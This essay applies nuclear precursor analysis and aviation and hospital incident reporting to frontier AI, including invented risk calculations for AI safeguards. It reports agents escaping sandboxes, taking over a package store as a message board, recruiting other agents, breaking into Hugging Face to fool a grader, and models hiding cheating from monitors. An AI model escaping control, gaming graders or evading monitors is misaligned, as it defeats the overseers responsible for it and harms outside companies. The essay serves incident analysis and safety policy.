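The people running the plant also learned little from their own near miss. A relief valve had stuck open there a year before the accident, and they responded by installing an indicator light in the control room. But the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, which added to the operators' confusion during the accident.

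American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO's staff read event reports from every American plant, identify those relevant to other plants, and send notices to the whole industry. The most serious notices contain recommendations, and INPO's inspection teams, which include staff from other plants, check whether managers have carried them out. The industry's insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so ignoring a recommendation can raise a plant's premium. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which helps it get candid answers but prevents outsiders from checking its work.

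Established high-risk industries routinely look for near misses as part of detecting incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

There is some evidence that the lesson of Three Mile Island spread, because crews at two other plants later responded correctly to relief valve failures. In February 1980, the Crystal River plant in Florida lost power to many of its instruments and a relief valve stuck open. About 70% of the affected instruments were dead or inaccurate. The operator decided there was too little information to justify turning off the emergency pumps and left them running. About 43,000 gallons of water spilled inside the containment building, but the core was safe. In June 1985, a relief valve failed to close properly at Davis-Besse itself. Operators there made a different mistake, which cut off the emergency water supply to both steam generators,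 but they shut the relief valve's backup and restored the supply.

### How precursor analysis works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for near misses through its Accident Sequence Precursor program. The NRC set up the program in the summer of 1979, after a review group recommended in 1978 that it analyze precursors as they occurred, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

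The program estimates how likely an event was to end in damage to the reactor core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method, which amounts to six steps:

1. Screen the reports. Plants must report certain events to the NRC, and reviewers drop about 85% of the reports because they meet none of the program's criteria for a closer look.
2. Draw an event tree. The tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and splits at each safeguard into one branch where it works and one where it fails. Some of the paths end in core damage.
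3. Enter what happened. The analyst sets the failure chance of each safeguard that failed to 1. The others keep their usual failure chances, even if they worked on the day, because they might not work next time.
4. Consider whether staff could have recovered. A crew may be able to repair a pump or use another one.
5. Calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards fail too. This is the event's score.
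6. Add the scores of many events and divide by the time the plants were running, to estimate how often core damage should happen.

In November 1979, for example, the Brunswick 2 reactor in North Carolina shut down automatically while one of its emergency cooling systems was out for maintenance. A second system started and then tripped, and operators restarted it by hand. No harm followed, but the NRC estimates that the event had a 3 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage.

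The fourth step contains a rule that AI companies could adopt. To get credit for a backup system, a plant has to show that a procedure for using it existed at the time, that operators had trained on the procedure, and that they would have had enough time to carry it out. Similarly, a developer that says its staff would have shut down a runaway agent should have to produce the shutdown procedure and the record of the last drill.

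The NRC uses three thresholds:

| Chance of core damage | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The lowest threshold is sometimes higher for an event that starts with a disturbance. The chance of core damage then has to be higher than in a standard event at the same plant, in which the reactor permanently loses its normal supply of water or its normal way of shedding heat. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused an automatic shutdown and cut off part of the outside power. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000,000, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in 1,000,000, so they did not count the event as a precursor (NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025)).

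The program also scores faults that exist before any disturbance. If a backup generator was unable to start for three months, the analyst calculates how much that raised the chance of core damage over those months. The score grows the longer the fault lasts, and it grows faster while another safeguard is also unavailable. Analysts therefore search a plant's other reports for overlapping faults, usually going back no more than a year. They also count equipment that was out of service for planned maintenance, even though nobody made a mistake.

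Overlapping safeguard failures are easy to miss in AI development because different teams own the safeguards. One team may know that a sandbox has an unpatched flaw, while another knows that monitoring is off for a certain type of test. Neither fact is alarming alone, but an analyst who had both reports, with dates, would see the weeks when an agent could have escaped the sandbox unmonitored.

### From single events to a rate

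*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) presented the program's first major results, covering 1969 to 1979. Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared the study for the NRC and listed 52 events it considered significant. The estimated rate of severe core damage was 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years (NRC), or one accident every 220 to 590 years of reactor operation.

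Three events make up most of the sum, so adding them roughly reproduces it. The Three Mile Island accident counts as 1 because the core was actually damaged. The NRC's current table gives 0.4 for the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, and 0.3 for the 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. The total is 1.7. American reactors had run for roughly 430 reactor-years by then, so the rate is about 4 per 1,000 reactor-years.

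The result was controversial because it was so high. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, at least 30 times lower. The NRC now says that its early, simplified calculations may have overstated the risk of some events. The estimate also described plants as they had been, and operators at many had since repaired the faults that produced the scores. Even so, a core had melted after a few hundred reactor-years, which is hard to reconcile with 1 in 20,000. Precursors at many plants also supported the higher figure.

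The NRC's scores don't measure how much the industry can learn from an event. The agency rates the 1977 event at Davis-Besse at 1 in 1,000, the lowest score that counts as significant, while Rancho Seco's score is 300 times higher. If the industry had circulated only its highest-scoring events, it might have left out Davis-Besse, the event that best foreshadowed Three Mile Island.

An event tree can also omit the branch that matters. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), few if any reactor engineers before Three Mile Island would have believed that operators could miss the signs of a stuck-open valve or cut the water supply when the reactor was short of water. An analyst in 1977 would probably have rated those errors very unlikely, although a crew at Davis-Besse had just made them. Analysts therefore have good reason to read the description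 of a near miss before scoring it. In early 2026, an event tree for an AI agent working alone in a sandbox would probably have had no branch in which the agent recruited other agents through a package store.

### A worked example for AI

Suppose that four safeguards stand between an AI agent and a break-in at another company. The numbers below are invented.

| Safeguard | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
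| The sandbox blocks access to the internet | 0.1 |
| A monitor notices that the agent is trying to get out | 0.05 |
| Staff stop the run in time | 0.2 |
| The other company's defenses keep the agent out | 0.1 |

If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose the agent reaches the internet and the monitor misses it, but an engineer happens to notice and stops the run. Nobody outside the company is harmed. To score the event, the analyst sets the first two chances to 1 and keeps the other two unchanged, which gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. The engineer's success doesn't lower the score, since an engineer might not notice next time.

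The last two safeguards may also depend on each other. If staff fail to stop the run, the agent has days instead of minutes to look for a weakness in the other company's defenses. If this raises the chance that those defenses fail from 0.1 to 0.5, the score becomes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 1 in 10.

A company with five such events in a year would add up their scores. If the safeguards are independent, the total is 0.1, or about one break-in every ten years. If the last two are dependent, the total is 0.5, or about one every two years. Changing only the assumption about how those two safeguards interact makes the estimate from the same reports five times higher.

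### Why AI safeguards don't fail independently

Unlike a valve, an AI agent can look for another way past a safeguard after its first attempt fails, and many copies can try at once. If a sandbox has a 0.1 chance of failing against one agent, and the agents' attempts are independent, the chance that it fails against at least one of 50 agents is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%. If the agents share what they learn, as they did in the July 2026 incident, all of them can use a method that worked for one. An AI safeguard's estimated chance of failure therefore means little unless the analyst states how many agents it faces, for how long, and whether they can communicate.

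An agent may also respond to safeguards by trying several routes and using the least protected one, so the weakest safeguard matters more than their average strength. How hard the agent tries depends on its goal, which investigators may find difficult to establish.

Shared infrastructure creates a second problem, which nuclear engineers call common-cause failure. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 1975, beads from a water-treatment system clogged the strainers of the emergency feedwater pumps, which all drew from the same tank. The fire at Browns Ferry burned cables that served many systems and disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling.

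Artifactory, the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board and a way out, was a shared point of this kind. In the worked example, suppose an agent gets out of the sandbox by taking over the server that also runs the monitor. The monitor then fails whenever the sandbox does, and the chance that all four safeguards fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

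Nuclear analysts can include common causes in their risk models because they have decades of data on the same kinds of equipment. The NRC can say, for example, that an emergency diesel generator is out for testing or maintenance about 1.5% of the time. AI developers have much less data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that others have begun adapting risk methods from nuclear power and aviation, but that their use for frontier AI is still comparatively limited. A developer could get rough numbers by having a team attack its sandbox repeatedly, or by planting bad behavior in transcripts and counting how often monitors catch it. Those numbers would describe the models it tested, and might not hold for a more capable model.

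### What the estimate is still good for

A precursor score for AI shouldn't be publicized as the probability of disaster, but it can help someone decide what to do this week. On July 5, 2026, an analyst at OpenAI could have listed the barriers left between the agents and an outside company. The agents had already defeated the network controls in May, and no monitor was reading the chain of thought in these evaluations. The remaining barriers were the responders and the defenses of whichever company the agents attacked. If those two were similar to the last two in the example, the chance of a break-in was between 1 in 50 and 1 in 10. That range is wide, but even the low end would have been too high to resume the test.

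People doing the calculation also have to write down their assumptions. Someone who thinks the staff would surely have noticed has to replace 0.2 with a smaller number and defend it. The NRC's analysts list their main uncertainties and rerun the calculation with different values where they can. For AI, rerunning the calculation matters more than the first answer. If changing a chance from 0.05 to 0.5 would change a decision, the developer knows which safeguard to test next; otherwise, nobody needs a more precise estimate.

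Scores also help rank reports. In 2024, the NRC received 165 event reports, analyzed 24 of them, and found nine precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth, which the plant had not reported. An agency that received AI reports could use a rough version of the same filter by asking how many safeguards remained and whether they depended on the same system. That would take minutes per report and would separate a sandbox escape from a chatbot's rude answer without anyone having to agree on a probability.

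### Learning from many reports

Some lessons are visible only to someone who can read reports from different places. Each plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor might have thought its stuck valve was bad luck, but nine failures pointed to a fault in design or maintenance. The same applies to AI developers that buy tests from the same supplier. Anthropic and Meta both used Irregular, so a central reader with reports from both companies would have had a strong reason to call Irregular's other customers.

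Some industries have a central body, such as the NRC, that collects and analyzes precursors, while others leave this to companies or individual sites, according to *Flirting with Disaster* in Issues in Science and Technology. For frontier AI, each developer would have to do the first analysis, because only its staff know how its systems fit together. To find patterns across companies, a central body would still need developers to report at least the shared component, the supplier, the agent's method and the safeguards that failed.

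The NRC's public database, described on the page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, lets anyone sort precursors by plant, cause, equipment and duration. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, which ties the record for any three years. Yet the NRC's statistical test found no significant trend in these failures over the decade. An engineer should probably look into the generators anyway, because a significance test can easily miss a real change when there are so few events, and checking a generator is a small burden compared with waiting for more of them to fail.

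Software could help find clusters of similar reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe a project by Mylius (2024) that used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to what could have produced it. These suggestions need checking, as did the model's sorting of agents' motives in the July 2026 inquiry. A person might use the software to find ten similar reports and then read each one.

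Human labeling hasn't gone well so far. The AI Incident Database planned to have safety experts label each incident with its possible technical causes, but Richards and colleagues report that no incident had such labels by 2025.

#### Missing denominators

The NRC can calculate the number of precursors per reactor-year, but AI has no agreed equivalent of the reactor-year. A developer could count agent runs, hours of activity or commands agents sent to their tools, and each would give a different trend. If agents work ten times longer per task than they did a year ago, incidents per task could rise while incidents per hour fall.

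Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in every 47,000. But an agent can only break into a real company if it can reach one, and many of those runs may have had no internet connection. Dividing by only the runs in which the connection was open by mistake would be more useful. That rate would be higher, and other developers could use it to better estimate their risk if they made the same error.

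Every quarter, developers could report a few denominators for calculating incident rates, split by how much access the agents had. Agents with no network connection should be counted separately from those with administrator rights because their risks differ.

#### Models that change between reports

Even the nuclear record, which covers similar reactors over more than 50 years, isn't fully comparable over time. The screening rules of the 1970s and 1980s usually excluded failures when a backup was still available. The NRC therefore thinks its precursor counts for those years are too low, while some of the scores may be too high.

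AI changes much faster. A developer may replace its main model several times in a year, and incident categories become outdated too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification by technique made before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Constantly revising the categories solves that problem but breaks comparisons with earlier years. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small fixed set of categories, such as which safeguard failed and how far the agent got, and let the technical labels change. The fixed categories will still apply to a model that works in some new way.

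A developer can also apply a lesson to later models by turning the incident into a test. It would recreate the situation, such as an impossible task and a shared package store, and run every new model in it before giving that model wider access. A failure would be strong evidence that the old lesson still applies, but a pass would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because models increasingly recognize tests and may have seen published accounts of the incident.

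### Checking that somebody fixed the problem

Organizations can record a lesson without acting on it. The NRC looked at precursors from the past decade in which an inspection finding had significantly raised the risk. The most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programs, which are the systems plants use to fix known problems. The nuclear industry has inspectors and more than 40 years of shared reports, but it still struggles to finish fixing the problems it knows about.

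The NRC's precursor program publishes each final analysis and sends it to the plant to consider, while inspectors handle enforcement separately, so the program doesn't close this gap by itself. INPO visits plants to check on its recommendations, which is closer to what AI development needs.

A tracking system for AI would record, for each recommendation, which companies received it, whether they use the affected component, who is responsible for the fix, and how they tested it. The record of testing matters most. After OpenAI repaired Artifactory in early July 2026, agents escaped by other routes within about a day of the evaluations resuming. A tracking system that recorded only "flaw patched" would have marked the problem as solved. A better test would have been to let a team, or a closely watched agent, try to escape the repaired system before the evaluations resumed.

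Sometimes nobody will have the power to require a fix. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reporting system can show where existing regulators could already act and where the law leaves a gap. If ten reports name the same supplier and no agency has authority over suppliers, legislators have a specific gap to close.

### Does reporting reduce accidents?

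Nuclear power and aviation have the most encouraging long-term numbers, but neither industry's data can isolate the effect of reporting. The rate of precursors at American nuclear plants fell significantly between 1969 and 2023, though the overall rate showed no significant trend from 2015 to 2024. The NRC credits the long-term decline to its own and the plants' initiatives, but warns against judging safety from precursor data alone. Plants also changed their equipment, control rooms and operator training between 1969 and 2023. Every plant had to report, so there is no group without reporting to compare them with.

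Richards and colleagues note that many people attribute much of the improvement in aviation safety to shared accident databases. The best-known figure comes from the Federal Aviation Administration, which says that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. It credits this partly to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of American regulators and companies that studies accident and incident data, chooses safety measures and tracks whether airlines adopt them. But it also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from reports, including the ones pilots file confidentially.

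Medicine has more direct studies, with less favorable results. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, and 35 looked at its effects. Hospitals changed some procedures in response to reports, but the review found little evidence that patients fared better or that reports changed the management problems behind the errors.

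One of the more positive results came from a rural hospital in Australia. *Detecting and reducing hospital adverse events* (Wolff et al., 2001) describes a program that combined incident reports with a systematic review of patients' records, then changed procedures to prevent the problems it found. Over eight years, the share of inpatients who suffered an adverse event fell from 1.35% to 0.74%. The study had no comparison hospital, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall. The program also didn't rely on staff to report everything, so the study tested record review as much as reporting.

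Staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. Sari and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, reviewed the notes of 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. They found 324 incidents in the notes and the hospital's reporting system combined. The reporting system contained about 17% of these incidents and only 5% of those that harmed patients. A hospital with few reports could therefore be very safe, or its staff could be leaving incidents unreported.

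AI developers have an advantage in finding unreported incidents because agents leave transcripts. Each month, a developer could have someone closely review a random sample of runs and count how many of the problems found were already in the incident system, to estimate the share of incidents that the system misses. Anthropic did this on a large scale when it searched past transcripts and found break-ins that nobody had reported at the time. Regular sampling would also make a rise in reports easier to interpret, since the developer could tell whether agents were behaving worse or staff were noticing more.

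Together, these studies are good evidence that reports can lead to useful changes, but much weaker evidence that collecting them is enough. The successful programs chose specific fixes and followed up on them. A government that funded an AI reporting portal but no analysts would be copying the part of these systems with the least evidence behind it.

### Do small failures predict large ones?

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the small events at the bottom would reduce the large ones in proportion. In 1969, Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found different ratios but the same shape.

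If the triangle holds for AI, developers can learn about catastrophes by counting minor failures, which are common. Otherwise, a falling count could give them false confidence.

In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety engineer Fred Manuele criticized the original evidence. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratios because his records have not survived. Heinrich also described groups of similar accidents to the same person, which is much narrower than all the mishaps at a company. Other researchers have found cases where the relation between accidents and deaths is reversed. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, years with more reported accidents tended to have fewer deaths. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that among large American airlines in the 1990s, those with more nonfatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. One possible explanation is that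 safer organizations report more.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is the standard warning against relying on the wrong safety measure. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. A drop in slips and falls is little evidence of whether a tower is about to overflow with flammable liquid.

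Some evidence still supports the triangle. Yorio and Moore (2018) followed more than 25,000 American mining sites over 13 years and found that sites with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death later. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries on British railways. Only 3 of the 21 causes differed significantly in how often they appeared at the three levels of severity.

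These findings are compatible if small events predict large ones only when they share a cause. A stuck valve at one plant is evidence about the risk of a meltdown at another plant with the same valve, but a sprained ankle at either plant is not. A plain count of events can also mislead. Of the 74 precursors that the NRC identified from 2015 to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If the count fell from 74 to 60, a regulator would learn almost nothing about the change in risk without knowing whether those two were still on the list.

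For frontier AI, cheating on tests is a more relevant warning of a serious break-in than a count of all chatbot errors, which would be close to useless. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to fool a grader, so a model that often cheats on harmless coding tasks shows a tendency that could matter much more when it has network access and a hacking task.

A count of small failures is a warning of larger ones only if developers don't train models directly to lower it, since this training can teach a model to hide its cheating. The count would then fall while the chance of a large failure stayed the same or rose. Before treating a lower count as progress, a developer should check it against a method it didn't use in training, such as close human review of a random sample of runs.

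## Why would companies and their staff report failures?

When a developer reports a failure, it bears most of the downsides and others get most of the benefits. The report may give a plaintiff evidence, worry customers and shareholders, and encourage legislators to write stricter rules. The developer already knows about the failure, so it gains little by telling others, and its competitors learn to avoid the same mistake without having made it themselves.

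Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting a flaw in a sandbox costs a company $10 million in lost sales and legal fees, and that the warning saves each of five competitors $4 million. The industry gains $10 million overall, but the reporting company loses $10 million. It might report anyway if it expected the others to do the same, though it would do better by staying silent while they reported.

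A legal duty with a small fine barely changes this. If there is a 10% chance that anyone discovers the company didn't report a failure, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million adds an expected cost of $100,000, which is 1% of what the company saves by staying silent. The damage to its reputation from being exposed is probably a stronger deterrent.

Employees face a similar problem. An engineer who reports their own or a colleague's mistake risks their career to help people they may never meet. American aviation has worked on both problems for 50 years.

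### The warning that stopped at United Airlines

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), United had recently started a program that let crews report safety problems anonymously, and these pilots used it. United warned its other pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, was also told. But there was no accepted way to get the warning to other airlines' crews.

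United's pilots had been candid, but their information did not reach the others who needed it. A system that persuades or requires people to report can still leave the next crew uninformed if it doesn't circulate the reports.

The FAA set up a national reporting program in spring 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it, but pilots didn't trust the promise. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) gives two reasons. Many in aviation believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted data they had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA had also run a near-collision reporting scheme from 1968 to 1971 and withdrew its immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the scheme.

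The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. Charles Billings, a NASA scientist who helped run the system, counted 1,464 reports in its first quarter.

The effect of immunity on the increase is hard to isolate, although Eisenbraun reads the increase as support for immunity. The FAA's own program had already offered to waive punishment, so the bigger change was in who received the reports. Pilots' and controllers' organizations also agreed to recommend the new system to their members. The collapse of the 1968 scheme is better evidence for immunity, because the FAA ran that scheme throughout and reports fell after it withdrew the protection.

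### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

A report passes through five steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident on a NASA form. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate identification strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies to the FAA and the names still attached.
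3. An analyst with experience in that part of aviation reads each remaining report and may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also removes names and other identifying details from the report.
5. NASA alerts the FAA, an airport or another body that can fix an urgent hazard. It also publishes selected reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter.

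The returned strip works as a receipt. If the FAA learns about the mistake from someone else, it can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine eligible reporters or suspend their licenses. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for this protection. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

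William Reynard, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, distinguished two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" means the FAA can't use the report as evidence, while "transactional immunity" means it won't punish the person for the event. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he called use immunity essential but thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity.

He also thought that people would stop reporting if they saw no results. NASA therefore sent each reporter a thank-you letter and the latest newsletter along with the strip, and encouraged analysts to add a personal note.

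The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has issued about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. Analysts can't easily discard the rest, because a report that looks trivial may match another one. In the 1970s, for example, a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night was told he could descend to 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

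### Does immunity protect careless people?

In March 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would end the waiver of punishment. At the time, one person's report protected everyone involved in the incident. Bond said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

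The FAA itself was responsible for some of the blocked cases. It had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an incident, and Congressman John Burton found that about 28% of the cases had failed because the FAA didn't or couldn't ask in time. He traced another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. The remaining cases still included dozens of pilots who may have escaped punishment because they had filed a report.

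The two sides compromised that year. The waiver now covers only the person who files, and anyone with a recent violation loses it. Reynard thought the broader waiver would eventually have ended the program. Reports rose from over 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to more than that every month, although pilots' groups had warned that weaker immunity would stop the reports. Growth in air travel explains some of the increase, and the compromise may explain some too, since each crew member now has a reason to file separately.

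The objection that immunity protects negligent people is strongest against a broad waiver of penalties. Aviation's narrower waiver can still excuse a careless violation if it wasn't deliberate, but only once in five years for each person and only if they report it quickly.

OpenAI discovered on July 5, 2026 that agents had taken over Artifactory. Under similar rules for AI, it could have avoided a fine for the takeover by reporting it by July 15. The waiver would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because that harmed an outsider, much as an accident does in aviation. Nor would it have covered a second takeover within five years. The rules would have given OpenAI a reason to report early without protecting it from penalties for what happened after it resumed testing.

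But a waiver matters less to a large company than to a pilot, whose living depends on a license. A $1 million fine is minor for a frontier developer, and a regulator can't waive a victim's lawsuit or bring back lost customers. Use immunity would be more valuable. A law could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let them demand the logs, messages and testimony behind it.

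Protecting reports from use in court would deny plaintiffs what might be the clearest account of the failure. The loss is smaller than it seems, because Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often stop investigators from writing such an account when a court might see it. Protecting the report but not the underlying facts also removes the main incentive for abuse, because a company couldn't keep an embarrassing log from plaintiffs by attaching it to a report.

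### Why hospitals miss so many failures

Experience in medicine shows that a reporting system may collect little when filing a report is one more task for busy people. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services has repeatedly compared harm found by reviewing Medicare patients' care with the events that hospitals recorded. Its 2012 study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that the systems captured about 14% of harmful events. Staff had not considered 61% of the harmful events reportable.

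A 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, looked at events from October 2018. Hospitals missed 49% of them, according to TechTarget, which describes this as an improvement on 2012. Part of the improvement may be because the later study also counted events that hospitals had caught through other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly. They investigated few of the events they did capture and made improvements after even fewer.

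Making reports mandatory helped only somewhat. In a companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals had captured 94 harmful events, 15 of which they had to report to federal or state authorities. They reported five of those 15 (33%) and seven of the 79 that they didn't have to report (9%), though 15 events are too few for a precise comparison. If hospitals capture half of all reportable events and report a third of those, authorities hear about roughly one in six.

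Fear is one reason people don't report failures. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of 110 articles, counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions, including 30 of lawsuits and 24 of blame. Problems with the reporting process came next, with 110 mentions. These counts reflect how often researchers wrote about each barrier, which may not match how much it matters in practice. But more than three-quarters of the mentions concerned something other than fear, so immunity alone would leave many barriers in place.

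Building reporting into ordinary work may do more to increase reporting. *Registration of catheter-related complications in adverse events reporting systems* found that six Dutch hospitals registered less than a quarter of the complications it studied. It contrasts this with the Dutch national register of surgical complications, which is part of surgeons' daily routine and captures 85% of serious adverse events.

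AI developers could do something similar, since agents already leave detailed logs. Software could open an incident record whenever an agent reaches a blocked address or gains new access rights. Someone would have to explain why the event didn't count as an incident. Currently, an engineer first has to recognize that something is worth reporting, which OpenAI's on-call staff may have failed to do on June 27.

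### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend three channels for reporting AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents to an outside body. Individuals and organizations could report others voluntarily under clear rules. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have an easy way to report what they see. One authority would set the minimum information required in all three kinds of report, and each agency could adapt these requirements to its own field.

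Each reporting channel has a different weakness when used alone. Mandatory reporting misses whatever the law doesn't define. Reynard adds that it may produce more reports but worse ones, because people who have to file tend to write superficially and worry about how the recipient will use the information. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in health care had left out incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Citizens can report only what is visible from outside.

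The incidents of 2026 support using several channels. As far as is publicly known, none of the serious ones came to light through a mandatory report. Companies disclosed some themselves and the press revealed others, so California would have missed some if it had relied on either source alone.

Evidence from medicine also suggests that outsiders notice different things. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* examined 498 adverse events that reviewers had found in patients' records, and only 18 of them appeared in any of four reporting systems. Staff and patient reports covered about the same number of these events, although staff had filed more than five times as many reports. A patient's report was therefore much more likely to concern one of them.

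In AI, the party harmed by a failure, like the patient in medicine, is often another company. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, and other companies whose systems are attacked by agents will sometimes notice before the agent's developer does. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to give users, other companies and outside researchers a clear way to report incidents to the developer. A public body should offer one too, because a victim may not know whose agent attacked it.

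### What companies had promised by 2025

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for evidence of how leading developers reported incidents. The table gives its findings for five Western companies.

| Company | Framework for reporting serious incidents | Commitment to notify a government | Public reports on misuse of its AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Yes, if a model needs protections above a set level | Two in 2025 |
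| OpenAI | None found | None found | Eight from February 2024 to October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | None found | "Aims" to share information if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety | One in January 2025 |
| Meta | None found | None found | None on frontier models |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |

A company marked "None found" may still have had an internal procedure. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans for AI safety incidents, with on-call staff and thresholds for escalating a problem. The findings also date from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the July 2026 incident, so some companies have probably changed their practice.

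The last column shows how incentives affect disclosure. Reports on misuse describe criminals and foreign governments that tried to exploit a company's models and were usually then banned. These reports help other developers and make the company look vigilant. A report that the company's own AI agents had bypassed its controls would make it look careless, and companies published few such reports before July 2026.

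China's rules on reporting illegal content have little to do with a model escaping control. But one Chinese developer, Z.ai, told the institute that it had run an emergency drill within the past year and set up 24-hour contacts with government agencies. That is more than the institute found for most Western companies, though the information comes from Z.ai itself.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

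Companies that share information only with each other can avoid much of the commercial and legal risk of reporting, since customers and plaintiffs don't see what they share. They can also insist that every participant contributes. The Frontier Model Forum based its March 2025 agreement on this idea and included legal terms meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

The agreement covers only vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and planning for incidents, so a competitor may not use a warning about a model's weakness to improve its own product in other ways.

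This scope may be too narrow for the lessons of 2026. The message board that OpenAI's agents built would probably count as a dangerous capability, because the Forum includes model autonomy in that category. But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are mostly ways of attacking a model, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The flaws in Artifactory were in another company's software, and the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests came from a misconfiguration in exercises built by a supplier. The Forum could easily add shared software and suppliers to its list.

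The Forum calls its first year's results "promising" and says that shared information led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms. It gives no examples and no count of what companies shared. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used, and found no public evidence that xAI, which isn't a member, shares such information with other companies. The Forum could publish the number of warnings, how quickly members acted on them and how many concerned a member's own failure, without revealing anything sensitive.

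### Confidential reports and the public's right to know

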